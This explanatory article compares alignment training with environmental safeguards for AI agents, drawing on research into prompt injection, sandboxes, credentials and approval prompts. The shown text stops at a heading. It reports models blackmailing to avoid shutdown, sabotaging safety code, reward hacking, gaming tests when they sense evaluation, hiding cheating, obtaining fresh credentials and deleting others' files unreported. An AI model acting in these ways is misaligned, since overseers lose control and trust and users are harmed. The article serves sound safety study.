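# Environmental safeguards and the alignment of AI agents as layers of protection

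## What are the two kinds of protection?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code, sending messages or paying bills, rather than only answering a user. Recent agents mostly run on a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, which developers have connected to tools such as a web browser or a mailbox. People can keep an agent from doing harm in two ways. The first is alignment, which means training the agent so that it has no inclination to do harm. The second is to use environmental safeguards, which means that the people who run the agent, and the people it deals with, arrange its surroundings so that a harmful action fails, or so that somebody notices the harm and repairs it.

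### Why acting in the world matters

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots and conventional programs. An agent deals directly with the world, for instance with a site that sells flights, while a chatbot deals only with its user. An agent can also work from instructions that leave a good deal unsaid, while a conventional program carries out a fixed procedure, such as sorting a list. Because a chatbot deals only with its user, a person stands between its text and any effect the text has. If it drafts a fraudulent letter, somebody still has to decide to post it. Nobody had to design this check, and it disappears when an agent can post the letter itself.

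An agent's reliance on other people's systems also creates a new place to intervene. Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, starts from this point in *You Should Work on Agent Infrastructure*, a short talk given at FAR.AI's Singapore Alignment Workshop in April 2025. Chan's example is an agent whose goal is to scam somebody on the internet. The agent has to reach the victim, keep up the exchange and obtain the bank details or get the money moved, and each of these steps runs through systems that other people own. If those people refuse to deal with the agent, it has no effect on the world, whatever its goal. Chan and colleagues make the general point that restricting an agent's interactions also restricts the damage it can do.

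It therefore matters where the agent ends and its environment begins. Chan and colleagues define the agent as the underlying model together with basic parts such as its memory and its scaffolding, the surrounding code that turns the model's output into commands. The tools it uses and everybody it deals with belong to the environment. So a spending limit inside a payment tool is a change to the environment, even when the firm that runs the agent set it.

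### A test for telling them apart

Researchers use the word "alignment" in several senses. Here it means shaping what an agent is disposed to do, mainly by training, so that it acts as intended and avoids harm. An environmental safeguard is a protection outside the agent that limits, checks, records or repairs what it does, whatever its dispositions. The two differ in whether they work through the agent's dispositions or through what it is able to do and get away with. A rough test for telling them apart is whether a measure would still do anything if the training had failed completely.

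*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) makes almost the same distinction. Its "intrinsic" guardrails shape what a model is disposed to do, and its "external" guardrails limit what the agent can do, whatever its disposition. The words "get away with" extend the distinction to safeguards that act only after the event. Neither a log of every payment nor an arrangement for reversing payments stops a bad one, but they help determine how long it stays hidden and whether the money comes back.

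Suppose a firm uses an agent to read and pay its invoices. The agent can open the mail, look up orders, mark deliveries as received and send instructions to the bank, and the firm has told it to clear the backlog by Friday. One invoice, from a regular supplier, is for goods that never came. The agent's permissions allow it to mark the goods as received and pay, because marking deliveries is part of its job. Alignment can prevent this harm, because an agent with the right dispositions will report the missing goods instead of marking them as received, even if it misses the deadline. Another invoice contains a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material an agent reads and meant to make it act against its user or operator. The hidden instruction is to pay into an unfamiliar account, and the agent mistakes it for an order from the firm. An environmental safeguard can prevent this payment,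 for example a payment tool that accepts only accounts on a list the agent cannot edit.

Neither protection could have replaced the other. The list lets the false delivery through because the regular supplier is on it. Training can make an agent harder to fool, but the list still applies when the agent is fooled.

A firm that relies on both is practising defence in depth, which means using several protections so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in a passage quoted by the law firm Hogan Lovells, gives the same reason for stacking protections: when one fails, the rest "may still prevent harm".

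### Sorting the doubtful cases

Training is the clearest example of a measure that works through the agent's disposition. A system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model before any task, also works this way, although it is only text that anyone at the firm could rewrite in a minute. Suppose the invoice agent's prompt forbids payments above 5,000 euros. An agent that disregards the prompt can still pay 50,000. If the payment tool enforces the same limit by rejecting larger payments, the limit is an environmental safeguard and holds whatever the agent's attitude to it.

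The limit in the payment tool is a hard boundary, an environmental safeguard that uses a fixed rule to make an action impossible. Another is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. Permissions are also hard boundaries, and careful operators set them by the rule of least privilege, giving an agent only the access its task needs. *How we contain Claude across products*, by the AI company Anthropic, explains that if a password or key never enters the sandbox, nothing in the sandbox can leak it. This holds whether the attempt began with a careless user, an outside attacker or the model's own search for a shortcut. However, a fixed rule can be the wrong rule. If a fraudster gets an account onto the approved list, the payment tool will pay it every time.

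Classifiers, monitors and human approval are harder to place. A classifier here is usually a separate model that scores a message or a proposed action as harmful or harmless. A monitor watches what the agent does and raises an alarm. Human approval means that the agent waits for a person to say yes. All three are outside the agent and keep working if its training has failed, so by the test they are environmental safeguards. But they decide case by case and can be wrong, which makes them judging checks rather than hard boundaries. A clerk who must approve every large payment may stop a fraudulent one, or may approve it without checking carefully after dozens of others that afternoon.

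Developers disagree on whether classifiers belong with the model or outside it. Anthropic groups them with the model, along with system prompts and training. Hyland-Wood and colleagues likewise count classifiers on a model's inputs and outputs as intrinsic. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind put them outside the model in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Their first line of defence against misaligned AI is training to produce an aligned model. The second is monitoring and access control to limit the harm if training fails, which treats the AI as a company's security staff would treat an employee they cannot trust. The monitoring uses classifiers among other tools.

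Anthropic's reason for grouping protections this way is sensible. Its engineers want to know which protections can miss, and a classifier is itself a model, so it can miss just as a trained agent can. Separating fixed rules from everything probabilistic serves that purpose, but it is a poor way to work out whether a failure of training leaves a firm with no protection. A filter that blocks a harmful message does not change the agent's dispositions, and the agent would produce the same message again tomorrow. Hyland-Wood and colleagues' own definition of "intrinsic" seems to exclude such a filter.

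The term "system-level" can also mislead readers, because two papers use it in opposite senses. Shah and colleagues use it for measures around the model, such as monitoring. Chan and colleagues use it for interventions on the AI system itself, such as training, and contrast these with "agent infrastructure", meaning shared systems outside any one agent that shape how agents deal with the world.

A measure's location doesn't settle which kind of protection it is, either. Interviewing Chan in *Alan Chan on Agent Infrastructure*, Filan (2024) suggested sorting road safety measures into those that make the road easier to read, those that physically slow cars down, and those that identify bad drivers afterwards. Speed bumps and licence plates have obvious counterparts among environmental safeguards. Bright lane markings are as much a part of the road as speed bumps, but they help only drivers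 who mean to stay in lane. Chan's counterpart to lane markings for agents was to supply the relevant laws before each transaction, which Chan noted works if the agents are in some sense law-abiding. By the test, then, this measure works through disposition.

Punishment divides in a similar way. A record that lets a bank trace and reverse a payment works on any agent, but the threat of a sanction works only on an agent that changes its conduct in response. This is why Hyland-Wood and colleagues treat deterrence as acting through disposition alone, though the threat may still influence the person who started the agent. A monitor also begins to shape dispositions if developers use its alarms as a training signal. Shah and colleagues warn that the model may then learn to hide the bad behaviour instead of giving it up.

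### The distinction before there were agents to apply it to

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an earlier version of this distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more intelligent than people. He called the two approaches capability control and motivation selection. Danaher (2014) explains in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* that capability control limits what the machine can do so that it poses no threat whatever its motives are, while motivation selection tries to give it harmless or benevolent motives. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the book, lists the main forms of capability control. "Boxing" minimizes the machine's contact with the outside world. "Incentive methods" arrange its situation so that cooperating is in its interest. "Stunting" limits its abilities or its information, and "tripwires" shut it down if a test shows that it has crossed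 a boundary.

Capability control and environmental safeguards overlap, but they are not the same. Boxing is an early form of sandboxing. Incentives work only if the machine responds to them. Stunting limits the machine's intellect without changing its surroundings. A modern version is trying to remove a dangerous skill from a trained model, which Shah and colleagues described in 2025 as technically elusive so far. Such a measure limits what the agent is able to do, but it acts on the agent itself rather than on anything outside it, so it is neither alignment nor an environmental safeguard as defined above.

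The companion guide *Superintelligence 14* quotes Bostrom's conclusion that the question is which set of methods suits the situation, rather than which single method is best. It mentions one natural pairing, a machine that cannot leave its box and does not want to. But the two approaches did not have equal standing in Bostrom's book. According to *Superintelligence 20*, capability control was a short-term measure, and somebody would eventually have to get the machine's motives right. Anthropic's engineers also put containment first and steering behaviour second, but they count on the fixed boundary to hold when the probabilistic safeguards have all failed. The difference is smaller than it looks, because Bostrom had in mind a machine that might outwit any container, while Anthropic is describing products already on sale.

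People disagree about how much to worry that today's agents will outwit their safeguards. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) considers the objection that a capable enough agent will find the weak points in whatever confines it. It argues that the failures so far point to gaps in the boundaries, such as shared services and indirect routes, and do not show that containment itself is hopeless. That is a fair reading of past failures, but it cannot show that anyone will close every gap against a more capable agent.

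### Chan's argument for a backup

Chan argues in the 2025 talk that alignment is necessary but will not be enough in practice, so there should be a backup that changes the environment and not just the agent. Chan gives two reasons to expect agents to be misaligned once they are in use. The first is that good behaviour learned in training may not generalise, or carry over, to situations that training did not contain. An agent on a long task meets people, websites and other agents in combinations that its developers could not foresee. The second is that competing companies may do too little alignment work, or release a system before it is safe enough, because they would rather advance its capabilities.

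Chan told Filan in 2024 that environmental measures don't need to be sturdier than measures on the agent. The idea was to have both in case one fails, just as stacked slices of Swiss cheese can cover each other's holes. Similarly, societies train drivers carefully but still build roundabouts, because even good drivers make mistakes.

Both reasons are predictions about what will go wrong, and each needs its own evidence. Evidence about generalisation would have to come from testing trained agents in settings unlike their training. There are signs that Chan is right to worry. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same underlying model is when it runs as a chatbot. But fixed rules have a similar weakness, because people write them with particular situations in mind. Anthropic's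 engineers report that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are also better at finding routes around restrictions "nobody thought to write down". Unforeseen situations are therefore a problem for both kinds of protection, and the argument for a backup has to assume that they will not defeat both at once.

The claim about competition needs evidence that companies leave out alignment work they know how to do. It also gives Chan's argument less support if the same company supplies both protections, since a developer in a hurry can skip the sandbox as easily as the training. The argument is stronger where someone else runs the safeguard. For example, a website may turn away any agent without a valid agent ID, a record that can show which person authorised the agent. The website does this to prevent fraud on its pages, and it has that motive however little the agent's developer spent on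 alignment.

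## How far does alignment training carry over to new situations?

Developers can train an agent on only a limited set of situations. How far its good behaviour carries over to others depends partly on the training method, and researchers have identified some methods that work better than others in experiments.

### How developers align an agent

Training begins with pre-training, which has little to do with alignment. A developer has a neural network predict the next word across an enormous body of text and adjusts the network's numerical settings to improve its predictions. The resulting base model can continue almost any text, whether it is written as a careful accountant or a swindler would write it. The model has also picked up expectations about how AIs behave, probably in part from science fiction.

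The developer then fine-tunes the base model on transcripts in which an assistant responds well, which makes similar responses more likely. These collections can be small. InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, learned from about 13,000 demonstrations, according to *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026), which argues that safety belongs in the systems around a model.

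Comparing two answers is quicker than writing a good one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two answers to the same request, many thousands of times. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices. It then scores the main model's answers in place of people, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ng and colleagues cite a well-known collection of 161,000 comparisons. A model can also compare the answers if the developer gives it written principles to judge by.

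Such principles now play a larger part in training. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude describes how Claude should act and why, and OpenAI has a similar document called the Model Spec. Developers can use a document like this to draft and correct example answers. They can also train the model on essays and stories about the principles, the same way it learned from ordinary text in pre-training.

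Finally, the model practises using tools on tasks such as fixing code or finding a fact, and a program or another model scores each attempt. Most of these tasks reward skill, though some reward refusing harmful requests. The scorer checks only what its designers thought to check, so this stage can also reinforce reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

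### Why the sample matters

All the stages after pre-training can be put, a little roughly, in one formula. Training looks for the settings θ that maximise

E[r(x, y)], with x drawn from D,

where D is the collection of training situations, x is one of them, y is the model's response under the settings θ, and r is the score. The E stands for the average. Situations outside D do not appear in the formula at all. Two models can therefore have the same score on everything in D and behave quite differently elsewhere.

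In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a set of principles before fine-tuning them on examples. Two models trained on documents about different principles had different values after identical fine-tuning. The examples fitted both sets of principles, so they did not determine which set a model would follow in a new case.

How well alignment training carries over depends on how much a new situation differs from those in training. The essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* illustrates this with a network that learns to recognise forks. A familiar fork seen from an unfamiliar angle is hardly a new case, and a new fork of similar design is only slightly newer. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is very different from anything in training. Most tests of AI models resemble the fork of similar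 design, but agents in use meet many situations as unfamiliar as the wooden fork.

Long tasks put agents in new situations almost automatically. A chatbot's answer ends the exchange until the user writes again, but an agent's action changes what the agent deals with next. By its two-hundredth invoice, the invoice agent from the earlier example is working from its own notes, replies from suppliers and perhaps messages from other agents. The chance of an error also grows with the number of steps. If an agent went wrong in one step out of a thousand, and its errors were independent, it would go wrong at least once in about 63% of thousand-step tasks. Real errors are not independent, and a good agent corrects some of its own, so the figure only illustrates that a low error rate per step doesn't guarantee a long task without errors.

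In fictional tests in 2025, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations: the alignment training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, the training for skill might have caused it as a side effect, or the alignment training might not have covered such situations. They concluded that the third was largely responsible. Nearly all the alignment data was chat without tools, which had been enough when people mostly used the models for chat.

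They propose that the model fills such a gap by falling back on what it learned in pre-training, treating the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continuing as an AI in such a story might. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, although the rate was still quite high under its own name.

### Good behaviour can carry over

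To close the gap, Kutasov and colleagues compared several training sets. They tested the effect of each with three fictional scenarios in which an agent has a strong goal and can reach it unethically, by blackmailing somebody, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 acted unethically in 22% of runs on average.

The obvious remedy was to train on cases like the test. The researchers generated about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas and kept only those in which the assistant declined to misbehave. This barely reduced the rate of misbehavior on the test. The rate fell much further when they had the assistant explain its values while declining, although its actions in the transcripts were the same. In another training set, the user faces the dilemma. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight and asks for advice, and the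 assistant gives a careful answer but takes no action itself.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens (words or parts of words) | Unethical choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with the right choice | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with the right choice and reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
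| Advice to a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice set worked as well as the largest set of test-like dilemmas, with about 1/28 of the material. Its quality depended heavily on a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

More importantly, on a broader automated assessment outside the three tests, the model trained on advice misbehaved less than the models trained on test-like dilemmas. Anthropic also compared its released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on dilemmas like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those dilemmas. Training on dilemmas like the test had mainly improved results on the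 test itself.

The researchers also trained a base model on texts about the constitution and fiction about AIs that behave well, and blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. None of the stories centered on blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. In a separate experiment, the benefit of such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. Adding tool descriptions to chat exercises helped slightly even when the tools were of no use, presumably because the exercises then looked more like an agent's environment.

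These results are encouraging and count against the view that training only instills narrow habits. However, they come from one company's smaller models and from tests its own staff designed. Kutasov and colleagues do not fully understand why the documents work, and they do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in tasks that encourage it.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some independent support. In this project, AI agents developed fixes for ten known alignment failures, including deception and flattery. The best fixes also reduced the failures on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. This is good evidence that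 a fix for a known failure can carry over to new situations. But because all ten failures already had public benchmarks, the project provides little evidence about failures that nobody has described yet.

### Bad behaviour carries over as well

Training on a narrow task can also make a model misaligned in unrelated situations. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws into its code without telling the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including praise for tyrants and a stated wish to enslave humanity, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

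In a control experiment, the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class, and the same flawed code did not make the model misaligned. The misalignment apparently came from learning to be the kind of assistant that would give insecure code to an unsuspecting user. This fits Kutasov and colleagues' finding that the reasons shown matter more than the actions.

Later work reproduced the effect with other material. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports. They got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and found the effect even in a model with only half a billion parameters. Researchers at OpenAI traced the effect partly to the model's internal features that correspond to a malicious character. They also found that fine-tuning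 on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed it.

Reward hacking is a more realistic route to the same result than deliberate training on sabotaged code, because it can arise in ordinary training. Anthropic researchers tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025). They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training in which cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. At about the same point, its scores worsened on every test of misalignment, although the training had not rewarded the other misaligned behaviour. When asked to work on a safety research project, the model tried to sabotage the code in 12% of runs.

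Ordinary alignment training afterwards only partly fixed the misalignment. After feedback on chat-style requests, the model behaved well in chat but stayed misaligned on agent tasks. It worked better to prevent the cheating in the first place, to make the alignment training more varied, or to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this exercise. Giving permission cut the wider misalignment by 75% to 90% even though the model went on cheating, probably because cheating with permission does not imply a dishonest character, just as writing insecure code for a class does not. An August 2026 study by Anthropic, which InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions, also found that models which learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

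Training against misuse can carry over badly to new situations. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) draws on experiments with models trained to reject prompt injections, the hidden instructions described earlier. The models had learned to react to suspicious wording. In one set of attacks without such wording, a trained model deleted a user's account 78% of the time, while the model without this training refused. The trained models also failed at the first step on 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the model without this training.

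Li and Zhao conclude that no training on inputs and outputs can make an agent's actions safe, because whether an action is harmful depends on whether the user authorised it, and the text the model sees does not contain that information. This conclusion goes further than their evidence. An operator can tell the agent what it may do, even if the agent cannot always be sure who is speaking. The defences in these experiments also learned from labels that marked a text as harmless or as an attack without explaining why. Still, the results do show that extra safety training can make an agent worse.

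An agent can also pick up bad behaviour without any training, from what it reads while it works. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. The agents worked on problems in teams and could see a record of what teammates had submitted. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. Most agents copied a cheat even if the record labelled it as rejected. Vaid then gave agents a new problem and an empty record. Of those who had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had earlier seen an empty record. The underlying models were the same throughout, so an agent's disposition depends partly on what its teammates do. A developer who tests agents one at a time will miss this effect.

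### Why a good test score is weak evidence

Developers use tests to judge whether alignment training has worked, but models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the model had become much better at recognising tests and choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When researchers altered the model's internal activity to weaken its awareness of being tested, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The true rate may be higher, because the alteration only partly suppressed that awareness.

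Sonnet 4.5 is also the model that Anthropic trained on dilemmas resembling its tests. That training may have helped it learn to recognise staged dilemmas. Neither source establishes this, but it would explain why a near-perfect test score went with worse behaviour elsewhere.

Apollo Research and OpenAI met the same difficulty when they tried to train scheming out of models directly. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written principles against covert action before acting. Covert action meant deliberately withholding or distorting information that mattered to the task. Across 26 kinds of test, most of them unlike the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

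Taken alone, these would be among the best published figures for generalisation. But the trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. The researchers varied this awareness and found that increasing it reduced covert action, while decreasing it had the opposite effect. Part of the improvement may therefore be real, and part may come from the models behaving better when they suspect a test. The study could not fully separate the two.

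The problem was detectable only because the models wrote their suspicions down, which future models may not do. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey, who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, wants more use of methods that examine a model's internal activity directly, as the researchers did with Sonnet 4.5. Asking the model is a poor substitute. Constantin (2026) reported in July, in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it.

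Even if a model could not recognise tests, a low failure rate in testing would show less than it seems to. If an agent passes 1,000 random test cases without a failure, its true failure rate on cases of that kind is probably below about 0.3%, using the usual 95% confidence level. An agent that handles a million such cases a day could still fail up to 3,000 times daily. The test sets no limit on the failure rate for other kinds of cases. Betley and colleagues, for example, studied a model that gave misaligned answers only when a trigger phrase appeared in the question, so testing it without the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

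Test scores remain useful for comparing models, which differ widely. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing results from its own tests, including how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%. InternetUA reports rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. A firm's choice of model therefore matters a great deal, and developers evidently can make cheating much rarer.

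The figures are averages over 25 scenarios, however, and an average of 0.8% could mean that a model cheats in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them. This removes one source of inflated scores, but a model could still detect that a scenario is artificial. Cheating also depends on the setting. When agents in Vaid's experiments knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of them cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate do it. A firm therefore cannot assume that a model will cheat at the same rate in its own setting as in Gray Swan's.

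Lindsey's overall judgement in December 2026 was that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This judgement carries some weight because it came from Anthropic seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*. It doesn't contradict the earlier results, since a method can generalize far better than its alternatives and still fail to change behaviour in many situations. Other recent evidence fits Lindsey's view. Some agents have misbehaved after release in ways that earlier tests did not predict, and Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes 2026 case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels meant for monitoring AI.

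Models' typical conduct can support a more favourable assessment than the exceptions do. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), originally written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was very worried about future ones. The exceptions matter more to an operator, because an agent that pays thousands of invoices correctly can still empty an account once.

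### What training offers that a boundary cannot

Ng and colleagues point out that a fixed list of permitted tools keeps working however unusual the situation becomes. This is an advantage over training, but like any fixed rule, the list can stop only the kinds of harm that someone foresaw.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of Gray Swan's own scenarios, in which an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it. The job requires permission to delete files. A rule could protect files in use, but only if someone had thought to write it and the system tracked which files were in use. Otherwise, the only protection is an agent that considers whose file it is and asks before deleting it.

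Boundaries are better at keeping an agent within its authority. Li and Zhao cite a study in which leading models kept to the least access they needed in fewer than 15% of ordinary requests, with no attacker involved. They propose that a mechanism outside the model should check each action against the permissions the user has granted, but they list how to specify those permissions for open-ended tasks as an open problem. A user who asks an agent to "sort out" a dispute with a supplier has not decided in advance which concessions are acceptable, and would probably find it hard to list them all. An operator could have the agent ask about everything, but the agent would then be of little use.

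The blackmail test contains a smaller example of the same thing. Kutasov and colleagues reproduce a model's reasoning after the training on advice. The model rejects blackmail, then considers telling the company's leadership about the engineer's affair, which might delay the shutdown without any threat. It rejects this too, because the affair has no legitimate connection with the shutdown decision. The agent's job was to read and answer email, and its permissions would have allowed a message to the leadership. A fixed rule on recipients or attachments could not have distinguished that message from a proper one. A person or model reading the message might have, but only with good enough judgement to see what was wrong with it.

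## What can an operator's own safeguards stop, and what do they miss?

The company that runs an agent can confine the computer it works on, restrict the accounts and passwords it uses, and have a person or another model review its actions. Most of these measures are older than language models. Agents are harder to safeguard because they choose their own steps and need more access to be more useful. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a trade-off between flexibility and security. An agent that reads arbitrary documents, uses many tools and remembers earlier sessions can do more work, but it also gives an attacker more openings. Most safeguards therefore make an agent less useful, though how much less varies a great deal.

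### Sandboxes and network limits

In a sandbox, the operating system limits which commands an agent can run, and the agent does not control those limits. They also apply to any program the agent starts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes the sandbox in Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers. File isolation lets the agent change files only in its working folder. Network isolation sends all traffic through a proxy, an intermediary program outside the sandbox that connects only to approved addresses. Both are needed because an agent under an attacker's control could send out any password it had read if there were no network isolation, and could tamper with the system until it got network access if there were no file isolation.

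The invoice agent needs to reach only the mail server, the order database and the bank. If the operator allows connections only to those three, a hidden instruction to upload the customer list to an unknown website will fail, even if the agent tries to follow it.

This protection assumes that the approved routes are harmless. Anthropic warns in its documentation that any network access can leak whatever the agent can read, and that the agent can damage any folder it can write to. An outsider reported that files could leak from Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, through an address the product had to contact to function. Anthropic concluded that approving an address means approving everything anyone can do there, and it added a check on whose account each request belongs to. The fault was in a proxy that Anthropic had written itself, and the widely used isolation software around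 it did not fail.

In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such safeguards interfere with an agent's work. They gave six coding agents, all running on the same model, 23 programming tasks with traps in the surrounding material, such as documentation that presented a harmful step as required. They switched each safeguard on and off and counted how many of the attacker's intended effects occurred and how many of the task's requirements the agent met.

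| Safeguard switched on | Change in attack effects (percentage points) | Change in requirements met (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | −56.3 | −24.5 |
| Read-only mode | −7.5 | −34.0 |
| Only listed commands allowed | −48.1 | −1.5 |
| Listed dangerous commands blocked | −40.4 | +5.2 |
| Files limited to permitted folders | −48.1 | +0.3 |
| Limits on external tools | −28.1 | +0.5 |

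Zhu and colleagues tested each safeguard on its own set of tasks, so the rows can't be used to rank the safeguards. Network isolation cut attack effects from 57.1% to 0.8%, but of the 162 requirements that agents no longer met, 161 needed the network. A safeguard greatly disrupts work that needs the same capability as the attack, but barely affects other work. Blocking dangerous commands even improved the work, partly because some attacks had spoiled the reports the agents were supposed to deliver.

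A safeguard also has to be switched on and set up properly. Zhu and colleagues could confirm 205 safeguards across the 40 coding products they examined, and 109 of those were off until the user enabled them. They also mention that OpenAI and Anthropic reported failures of network isolation during cybersecurity evaluations.

### Credentials and permissions

A sandbox does little to help once a password has left it, because a thief can use the password from anywhere. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems, therefore uses credentials without ever holding them. When one of the agent's tools requests a password, it receives a placeholder that works only once. A proxy outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with a real credential in the tool's outgoing request, but only if the destination and the operation are approved for that step.

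The method assumes that the agent cannot reach the software that hands out credentials. In an early version it could, and when its credential expired during a test, the agent obtained a new one. Microsoft then moved the control software to a separate environment. The method also doesn't protect secrets that appear in material the agent reads. Microsoft's agent once found a customer's password in a file, repeated it in its report, and stored it in its memory with a reminder not to use it. The company is now piloting a filter that removes such secrets before the model sees them.

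Least privilege limits the damage from any cause, whether an attack, a mistake or bad training, but somebody has to know in advance what a task will need. *The Same Zero* (2026) reports a test of a filter that restricts an agent to the tools its task seems to require. The test used the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark in which agents do office work while attackers plant instructions in what they read. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 25.0% of its tasks, compared with 86.6% without the filter. A person who knew the job well would presumably choose the tools better, but an agent that discovers halfway through that it needs another one would still have to stop and ask for it.

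If an agent that serves several people has the same permissions for all of them, a junior employee can ask it to do things that the employee isn't allowed to do directly. Microsoft therefore sets up the agent's tools, memory and credentials according to the role of the person asking.

### Approval prompts

In principle, an approval prompt is the most flexible safeguard, because a person can object to something no rule anticipated. But the person has to read and understand every request, even after seeing many others.

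Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved about 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are for routine commands. The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, so they evidently would say no when the question seemed worth their attention.

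An experiment in the same article is better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent, and at some point in each session the vendor replaced one prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Real users may do somewhat better, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose, but this does not explain the decline over a session as easily.

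Anthropic reports that users start a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions with the permission checks off. Experiments by Zhu and colleagues suggest that this is risky when the material contains traps. When every request was approved automatically instead of being reviewed by another AI model, attack effects rose from 29.2% to 95.6%, while the requirements met rose from 77.1% to 95.4%. However, the AI reviewer did not get tired, as a person might.

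One remedy is to ask for approval less often. Anthropic's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use, because an agent needs permission only to go beyond the sandbox's firm limits. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes an agent that takes security rules into account when it plans, and so needs human approval less often than agents that encounter a rule only when it blocks them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that checking a sample of actions within firm limits catches more than asking a person to approve each one. That seems right for reversible actions, but it would suit the invoice agent less well, because the money may be gone by the time an auditor finds a bad payment.

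### Action classifiers

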